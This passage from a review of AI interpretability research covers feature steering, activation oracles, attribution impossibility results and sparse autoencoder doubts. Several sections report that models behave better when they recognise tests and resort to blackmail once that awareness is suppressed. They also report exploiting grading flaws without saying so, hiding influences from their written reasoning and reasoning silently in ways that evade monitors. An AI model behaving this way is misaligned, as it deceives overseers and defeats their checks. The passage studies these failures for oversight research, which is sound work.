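In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replaced those labels with tags that people had attached to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched a feature with a tag such as "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA on several forums, though prompting still did better.

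The change in features and labels probably accounts for most of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with randomly chosen features and the old labels, the results were about as poor as in AxBench. Using autoencoders with fewer active features made little difference, and filtering features by their effect on the output helped only modestly. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench applied one steering strength to every feature, but the AxBench paper describes choosing the best strength for each concept, so steering strength is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

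The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, because Wu and colleagues sampled concepts at random, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches. An engineer who needs to control one particular concept is closer to the AxBench situation and may find that no feature matches it well. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on those concepts, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have too.

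Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" and recommend it more for checking what a feature does than for products. They add that prompting is hard to match because developers train these models to follow instructions. The comparison may be unfair to steering as a scientific method, but prompting is an easier way to get a model to talk about a topic such as baseball.

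### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Asking doesn't help when a model suspects a test, because assuring it that the situation is real may only make it more suspicious. Anthropic had this problem in 2025 when it evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

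Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, which Nanda describes as along the lines of "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When the team subtracted this difference while the model took the tests again, misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts, although a year earlier Nanda's team would have predicted that they'd make such an abstract concept easier to control.

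The 8 percent is good evidence that the original result was misleading, but a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Google DeepMind considers the tests contrived. Subtracting the direction might also have caused the misbehavior rather than revealed it, if the direction contained something related to misbehavior. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but says researchers need to check for it. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to resort to blackmail, one of the behaviors the tests looked for. A model that stops mentioning tests may therefore still be taking them into account.

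### Searching for planted goals

Nobody knows exactly what an interpretability method should find in a commercial model, so its findings are hard to check. Marks and colleagues (2025) addressed this by fine-tuning a model to have a hidden goal and challenging other researchers to find it without telling them what it was. This is a fairer test of a method than asking whether its output looks sensible, because the researchers' answers can be checked against the known goal.

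Sparse autoencoders helped to uncover the goal, which fits Nanda's view that they are useful for discovery. But the searchers also had a dataset that included the documents used to plant the goal, which were a small fraction of the total but obviously suspicious. Semantic search, which finds text by meaning and doesn't use the model's activations, was a strong alternative. Google DeepMind thinks researchers learned a lot from the study about how to look for hidden goals, but doubts that this kind of search would work on a real one. A goal that arose by accident during training might not be stated in any document.

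### Putting activations into words

Researchers have since used planted secrets to test a more direct method, which is to ask a language model what another model's activations mean. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study and fine-tune it to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. After the second layer, the method adds one recorded vector $v$ to the vector $h$ at each placeholder:

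$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v$ and discards its length. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 50, the method shrinks $v$ to length 10 before adding it, so vectors from different sources have a similar strength.

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model was following, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. The last kind needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion parameters took the equivalent of only ten hours on one high-end chip.

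One test used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, even though it had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. The best earlier method that used activations named it 4 percent of the time. In another test, models followed a coded instruction while concealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. The best method that did not use activations was to start the user's next message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of three kinds of secret.

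An oracle's correct answers can still be misleading, because it might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text. For example, an oracle that recovered the words "two late payments" could correctly report that the applicant paid late, but the auditor could have read that on the application.

To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and recorded activations while the models read only "My name is" and a name. They then asked the oracle for details such as each person's favorite food and country of origin. None of the answers appeared in that prompt, so the oracle could get them only from what the model had learned. It was right about 14 percent of the time for open models, up from 5 percent without oracle training, and 35 percent of the time for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

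The oracle uses information beyond the text, but most of its answers on this test were wrong. It also isn't trained to express doubt, and often answers when it has little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no mechanism to inspect, which makes it a black box used to explain another. An auditor would have to treat its answers as hypotheses and check them some other way, for example by steering the model or changing its prompt.

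*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction among the reasons activation oracles are hard to evaluate. It improves the training conversations, gives the oracle activations from several layers and positions at once, and injects them more strongly. According to the paper, the largest further gains will probably come from a better training task that needs no labels.

### What the pragmatic program gives up

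Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, answered Nanda's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from outside to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture may be wrong. With a proper debugger, by contrast, the programmer can see several mistaken assumptions at once.

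Gao's other argument is about future models, which may differ greatly from current ones. Engineers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. A method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. This objection applies to the Sonnet 4.5 audit, since nobody fully understood what the subtracted direction contained. A similar subtraction might fail on the next model, and the tests would again show 0 percent.

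Gao also disputes the idea that only practical tasks give researchers useful feedback. They can measure how much of a model's behavior survives when they remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and make that test stricter as methods improve. All existing techniques score zero on the strictest tests devised so far. Gao sees this as room for progress, but it could also support Nanda's view.

A reply beneath Gao's essay questions whether full understanding is possible even for a single question. Being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which takes nearly all of the network's detail. Other components can also compensate when a researcher removes one. Someone who settles for less than certainty has already accepted most of the pragmatic position.

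Google DeepMind's team concedes to its critics that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. The team wants reverse-engineering to continue as "one bet among several", and argues only that too few researchers were doing practical work. It also warns that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a test but miss every carefully planned deception.

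### Can a network fit into a paragraph?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further than Nanda's team. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that, like the weather, a large network is a complex system whose behavior depends on many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast by following individual molecules. People can't fully explain their own choices either, and a driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces may be unable to say why.

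Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest argument is that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build something far smaller to do the same job. Rudin made a similar point about explanations that reproduce a black box perfectly. Any usable explanation must therefore leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

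Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field's record is poor. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months analyzing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task. They found components that seemed responsible, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the March 2025 result on harmful intent as well, and conclude that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources.

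The size of a network is a strong argument against trying to describe it completely, but a much weaker one against trying to answer a single question about it. Google DeepMind cites research that found a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, so removing it makes the model comply. This finding can be stated in one sentence despite the network's size. Size does, however, make it harder to show that a model never does something.

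Hendrycks and Hiscott favor representation engineering over studying behavior alone. This method looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. AI Frontiers credits it with making models more honest and harder to attack. It overlaps heavily with the probes and steering that Nanda's team uses, and it can be judged by the same tests. On AxBench, linear artificial tomography, a technique from the early work on representation engineering, scored 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering. A top-down approach therefore doesn't guarantee results, though forms of representation engineering that train the model may do better.

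A few months later, Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, replied to skeptics in general in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He makes the same comparison with biology as Goodfire and adds that biologists have a harder task but are not discouraged by it. He also argues that interpretability has produced improvements. For example, Zeiler and Fergus used their method of visualizing a vision network to build a better image classifier.

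Potts wrote in August 2025, however, that he still had no success story for safety. OpenAI had fixed ChatGPT's habit of flattering users by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no one traced the fault to a circuit or a set of weights. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the time when behavioral tests began to fail, as Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 did later that year.

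## Whether explanations report what the model computed

Explanations are hard to judge because one that only sounds plausible may look the same as one that matches the model's computation. Researchers therefore test explanations by changing the input or the model and checking whether the explanation still fits.

Attributions can fail such a test even when nobody has made a mistake in calculating them. The approval score from earlier is 10 for an applicant with neither a high income nor low debt, and 80 for one with both. Suppose a second lender's model agrees on those two cases but not on the others:

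| The applicant has | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| High income only | 30 | 50 |
| Low debt only | 20 | 40 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

In the first model, the points that high income and low debt contribute depend on the order in which they are added, but they average 40 and 30. In the second, high income always adds 40 points and low debt always adds 30. An applicant with high income and low debt therefore gets the same Shapley values from both lenders. Integrated gradients also gives the same attributions for both models.

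Yet if both lenders approve scores of 35 or more, the first accepts only people who have both advantages, while the second accepts anyone who has either. If an applicant with both advantages lost her high income, her score would fall to 20 with the first lender and she would no longer qualify. With the second, it would fall to 40 and she would still get the loan. She couldn't tell which would happen from her Shapley values alone.

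### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this problem affects every attribution method with two common properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the model's output minus its average over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

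A model with a single feature shows how the proof works. Completeness then fixes the attribution:

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's value and $\mu$ is the baseline. Suppose the applicant has four years of credit history and scores 50, and the baseline is a single customer who has ten years and scores 30. The attribution is 20. Between three and five years of history, one model might add 10 points for each extra year and another might subtract 10, but both could still score 30 at ten years. Both models would then give an attribution of 20, so the applicant can't tell from it whether another year of history would raise or lower her score. If the models scored 70 at ten years instead, the attribution would be −20, even though their scores between three and five years hadn't changed.

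Linearity extends the single-feature argument to models with many features. When a model ignores every feature but one, that feature's share is the same as if it were the only feature, so the argument still applies.

The main theorem concerns someone who uses an attribution to decide between two possibilities, for example whether more credit history raises the applicant's score or lowers it. Sensitivity is the probability that she detects a harmful effect when there is one. Specificity is the probability that she doesn't report harm when there is none. Each is measured on the model that gives her the most trouble. However she reads the attribution,

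$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets one half on each, which already adds up to 1.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take any value in a range around the case, and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the possible models include some that can bend in the way described. Large enough networks with ReLU units generally qualify, because they compute functions made of straight pieces. Purely linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them. The income and debt example illustrates the problem, but the theorem does not cover it because its inputs are yes-or-no.

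This worst-case result shows that someone who knows nothing about a network beyond its SHAP values has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing. It doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the sign of the attribution is wrong about the direction of the slope for curves of the form $ax^n - x$, which are too simple for the theorem to cover. With $a$ drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the sign is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time.

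Their experiments suggest that real networks have the same problem. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, made up of five tables (including one on credit approvals) and three image collections. They then shifted one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They used the results to check whether the attributions had predicted which direction raised the output, and whether the attributions had identified the features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but not reliably, and every method performed close to chance on the images.

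The success of plain gradients is consistent with the example that began the argument for integrated gradients, a function whose gradient was zero on a flat stretch. Zero is the right answer for someone on that stretch who wants to know what a small change would do. A refused applicant usually needs to know this too, rather than how much credit each input gets for the output.

### Running the model again

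Researchers read attributions as if they described the effects of changing an input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' relative risk of death. That doesn't follow, because a rule could help in some combinations with other rules, hurt in others and average out to zero.

The alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in a feature, and the user wants to know whether moving the feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that trying $n$ random values in that range never raises a false alarm and finds a real effect with a probability of

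$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs find the effect about 92 percent of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, exceeding 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs.

A lender whose model uses a handful of features can easily tell an applicant what another year of credit history would do by scoring her application with the extra year. SHAP can still help the lender choose the reasons to give in a refusal letter, but the lender should not imply that fixing the factor with the largest SHAP share would reverse the decision unless it has checked.

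### Pictures that hardly depend on the model

An attribution can also fail by having little to do with the model, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They tested saliency maps, which color the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the maps. A faithful map should have changed as the network lost what it had learned.

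Maps made from plain gradients changed when the researchers randomized the network's upper layers, but guided backpropagation, a method known for its crisp pictures, produced nearly the same maps as before. It was acting partly as an edge detector. People had probably found such maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird", whatever the network computed. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can change along with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

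Researchers also test attributions by deletion. They remove features from the largest share to the smallest and check whether the output falls faster than it does with some other order. The attributions for both approval models pass. In the first model, removing high income lowers the score of an applicant with both advantages by 60 points, and removing low debt lowers it by 50. In the second, the drops are 40 and 30. Deletion confirms that income matters more, but a ranking can pass this test even when the sizes of the shares are poor predictors of how far the score will fall. Deletion also creates strange inputs. If a researcher grays out part of a photograph and the score falls, the network may be reacting to the gray patch.

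Different attribution methods often produce different explanations of the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six of them, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, text and images. The methods often differed on which features mattered most and in what order. Most of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper had run into such disagreements at work and had no principled way to settle them.

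Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because different comparisons can correctly give different main reasons for the same refusal. But a bank that can choose among methods can choose the reason it prefers to give, and the applicant would have no way of knowing.

### Whether people notice a bad reason

Even a revealing explanation helps only if people act on what it reveals. In 2023 the medical journal JAMA published a randomized experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. They read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. They then saw predictions from an AI model, half of them from versions that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians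 also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was about two points smaller with the heatmaps, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are consistent with anything from 2.7 points more harm to 7.2 points less, and even a 7.2-point reduction would leave part of the harm.

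The heatmaps sometimes clearly showed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers had trained to predict age but presented to clinicians as a pneumonia detector. On one patient's X-ray, its heatmap highlighted the collarbones and vertebrae, which are outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

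Heatmaps also have a mixed record when the AI's advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, but the further gain was not significant. The review also covers a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trustworthiness. Such ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness, since an edge detector could earn them without using the model.

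Explanations in words may do better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. The plain diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

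Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 80 percent of cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a plain answer. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, they found no significant effect. They point out that this also removed cases where AI support could have made a larger difference.

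Spitzer and colleagues found that when both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step advice 30.4 percent of the time and a plain diagnosis with almost no explanation 30.6 percent of the time. When GPT-4 gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed its first suggestion 80 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch errors, but these figures support that only in comparison with the list. The study also didn't test whether the written reasoning described how GPT-4 had reached its diagnosis.

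### A language model's account of its own work

Testing whether a model's explanation reports what it computed requires another source of information about the computation. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs as that source when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel routes. In the first, which estimated the size of the answer, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which determined the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

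When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features for estimates and last digits as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, which did not require the model's explanation to match its method. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its answers more accurate.

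Graphs are incomplete, but an intervention gives evidence that the model uses the last-digit route. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a list of scientific references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if such features supply the last digit.

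A model's explanation can also be right about an important step. In another example, Haiku was given the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, severe pain below the ribs on her right side and slightly abnormal liver tests. Asked what other symptom to check for, it suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph showed that features for preeclampsia were active before the model named the condition. Suppressing them changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disorders, which the model had also represented. The diagnosis in the explanation had therefore affected the answer.

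In a third case, a man was short of breath and had swollen ankles, and the model recommended asking about chest pain because it could indicate several heart conditions. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell those conditions apart, but even with the graph, Lindsey and colleagues could not determine whether the model had compared them or had chosen a common heart symptom and justified it afterward. Someone with only the written explanation could not tell these three cases apart.

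### Hints that models use without mentioning

In the addition case, the model explained its answer after giving it. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, in text called a chain of thought. There is more reason to treat this text as part of the computation, because each token becomes input for the tokens that follow. But the layers can still compute things that never appear in the text, and the model can write steps that have no effect on its answer.

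Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One kind of hint was that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and another presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorized access to a computer system. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers checked whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged using the hint, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

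On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, in 39 percent. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in environments where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The model learned to do this in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of these environments it mentioned the exploit less than 2 percent of the time.

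*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a similar test. DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The paper also reports evidence that training with reward models makes a model's accounts less faithful, plausibly because reward models may give higher scores to answers that don't mention a cue's influence.

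*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the hint test to 12 reasoning models. Disclosure ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7 percent over 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, compared with 39 and 59 percent in two other studies. The three studies used different questions, hints and ways of judging the text.

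The judging method affects the results because a passing mention of a hint may or may not count as disclosure. *Lie to Me* used a Claude Sonnet model as its main judge. A second, two-stage procedure gave an average disclosure rate of 82.6 percent for the same models and reversed some rankings. The larger of two OLMo models scored 81.0 percent with Sonnet as judge and 71.9 percent under the second procedure, while the smaller scored 56.9 and 80.2 percent.

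These experiments are good evidence that reasoning models leave out things that changed their answers. They don't establish how often this happens in ordinary use, where nobody has planted a hint. Disclosing the hint also doesn't make the rest of the explanation faithful. A model could mention the professor's opinion, then describe a calculation that had no effect on its answer, and still pass the test.

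### Answers without written steps

A chain of thought is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. If the model has to write out the intermediate steps of a long calculation, leaving one out will probably make the answer wrong. When the model can do the whole calculation in its layers, it doesn't need the text, which is then more like an explanation written for the reader.

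Models now have less need to write out their reasoning. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. It based this on tests it runs before companies release their models. In one test, models had to solve math problems without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

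OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, reports that models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text from other models can both make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. Developers can't avoid this by fixing one mistake in training, because better text prediction is a large part of what makes each new model more capable.

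### Why an imperfect account can still be useful

Researchers who favor monitoring accept most of this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere, acknowledges that reading a model's reasoning will miss some misbehavior, as every other known method of oversight does. It recommends reading the reasoning alongside other safety measures, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it, since its usefulness may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors caught more when they read the reasoning than when they saw only a model's actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

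People can detect a common fault even if a model's explanations only sometimes mention it. Suppose a model often takes a forbidden shortcut and mentions it in 40 percent of those cases. Someone who reads ten transcripts in which it took the shortcut has a $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or 99.4 percent, chance of seeing at least one mention. If the model mentions it only 2 percent of the time, as in the worst of the training experiments, the chance is 18 percent with ten transcripts and 87 percent with a hundred. This calculation assumes that mentions occur independently and at the same rate in every transcript. If the model never mentions the shortcut in a certain kind of task, reading more transcripts of that task won't help.

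The same reasoning helps little with rare events. If a model does something catastrophic once, the monitor has only one transcript, and the chance that it contains an admission is 40 percent or 2 percent. When explanations don't mention a factor, that is also weak evidence that the model didn't use it. An auditor who finds no mention of race in a thousand explanations of loan decisions can't conclude that race played no part. She would learn more by changing the applicants' race, and details correlated with it, and running the model again.

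Some explanations are useful even if they don't describe what the model computed. The school method is a false account of how Haiku got 95, but it is a valid way to check that 95 is right. A radiologist can compare a description of a scan with the scan, and a correct description may help her whether or not it influenced the model's diagnosis. A refused loan applicant, however, needs a true account of the lender's model, and her own records can't confirm that her late payments counted against her. An engineer needs a true account too. If Haiku began to make addition mistakes and she believed its explanation, she would look for a fault in how it carries the 1, even though the graph suggests that it uses estimates and last digits.

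## Whether the parts researchers read are the model's own parts

An engineer who relied on the attribution graph rather than Haiku's explanation would look for the features that estimate a sum and supply its last digit. Those features belong to a transcoder that Anthropic trained to imitate Haiku, so changing the transcoder would not change how Haiku adds. The graph helps her repair Haiku only if something in Haiku corresponds to those features.

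Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues from more than a dozen organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems. They divide reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, working out what each part does, and testing the answer. If the split is wrong, researchers can do the other two steps carefully and still describe parts that the network doesn't have.

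### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for coincidences, so it found some that seemed to respond to the photographs. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that AI research has the same problem. Feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

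An autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "Dallas" even in a random network, because the network gives the word the same starting vector every time and its layers tend to keep similar inputs similar. A person can label that feature correctly, although the network does nothing useful with it.

So a readable label is weak evidence that a model has learned a concept, and weaker evidence that the model uses it. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to say how uncertain they are. The Dallas experiment provides stronger evidence than a label, because swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the original model's answer. A random network could not have produced that result, because it can't name capitals.

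Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn substantially different features if their training starts from different random numbers. This matters for repairs because the effect of deleting a feature depends on the dictionary it comes from. Suppose a model's activation is (3, 4). A dictionary with the features "right", along (1, 0), and "up", along (0, 1), represents it as 3 of "right" and 4 of "up". Another dictionary, with a feature called "diagonal" along (0.6, 0.8), represents it as 5 of "diagonal". Both rebuild the activation exactly, but deleting "right" leaves (0, 4), while deleting "diagonal" leaves (0, 0). The sparsity penalty is lower with "diagonal" here, since 5 is less than 7, but it would be lower with "right" for an activation of (3, 0). Over a large body of text, the two dictionaries might have nearly equal penalties.

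Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much data it takes for features to stabilize. They trained autoencoders on activations from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Using the largest run as the reference, they paired each feature from a smaller run with one from the reference, choosing the pairs that maximized total similarity, and counted the close matches. For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of features matched closely after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million.

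Yet even the autoencoders that saw only 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Their features were often just as easy to label, and in some settings easier. Good reconstruction and good labels therefore don't show that a feature would reappear in another run. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if certain conditions hold. One condition, which isn't guaranteed to hold for a language model, is that only one dictionary is best for the training objective, ignoring the order of its features.

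The disagreement may be a smaller problem than it appears from the percentages. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction. These features also fall into groups that cover the same few directions in every run, so an engineer might do better to edit a whole group than to rely on any one feature in it.

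Another concern is that autoencoders leave out some of the information in a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replace the real activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

The usual way of reporting this damage, as a rise in the model's prediction error (its loss), makes it look smaller. Loss falls more and more slowly as developers add computing power, so the last small improvements are the most expensive. Suppose that loss $L$ is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is computing power and the exponent is invented for illustration. The computing power that the reconstruction wastes is then

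$$\frac{C_{\text{original}}}{C_{\text{equivalent}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{with autoencoder}}}{L_{\text{original}}}\right)^{20}$$

A 0.5 rise in loss undoes about an eightfold increase in computing power if the loss starts at 4.5, but more than a 300-fold increase if it starts at 1.5. Neel Nanda replied that Bushnaq's point seemed true, though converting loss into computing power is hard to do accurately. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

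That was in 2024, but the problem remains. Anthropic's 2025 replacement model predicted a different next token from the original model on half of the test prompts.

### Cammarata's case for reading neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence, some of which he had helped produce. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found that only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

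The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and "cats and cars" was a poor label for it. An engineer who believed the neuron stored two concepts might try to split it, but a V detector wouldn't need splitting, only later neurons that combine the V with fur or headlights.

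Cammarata also reexamined a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They had concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure this kind of storage would require.

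He then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to deep networks, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer made sense, but he found 99 to 100 percent of those in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret. He blames the difficulty with the original on a design that overloaded the later layers and on weak tools for inspecting them.

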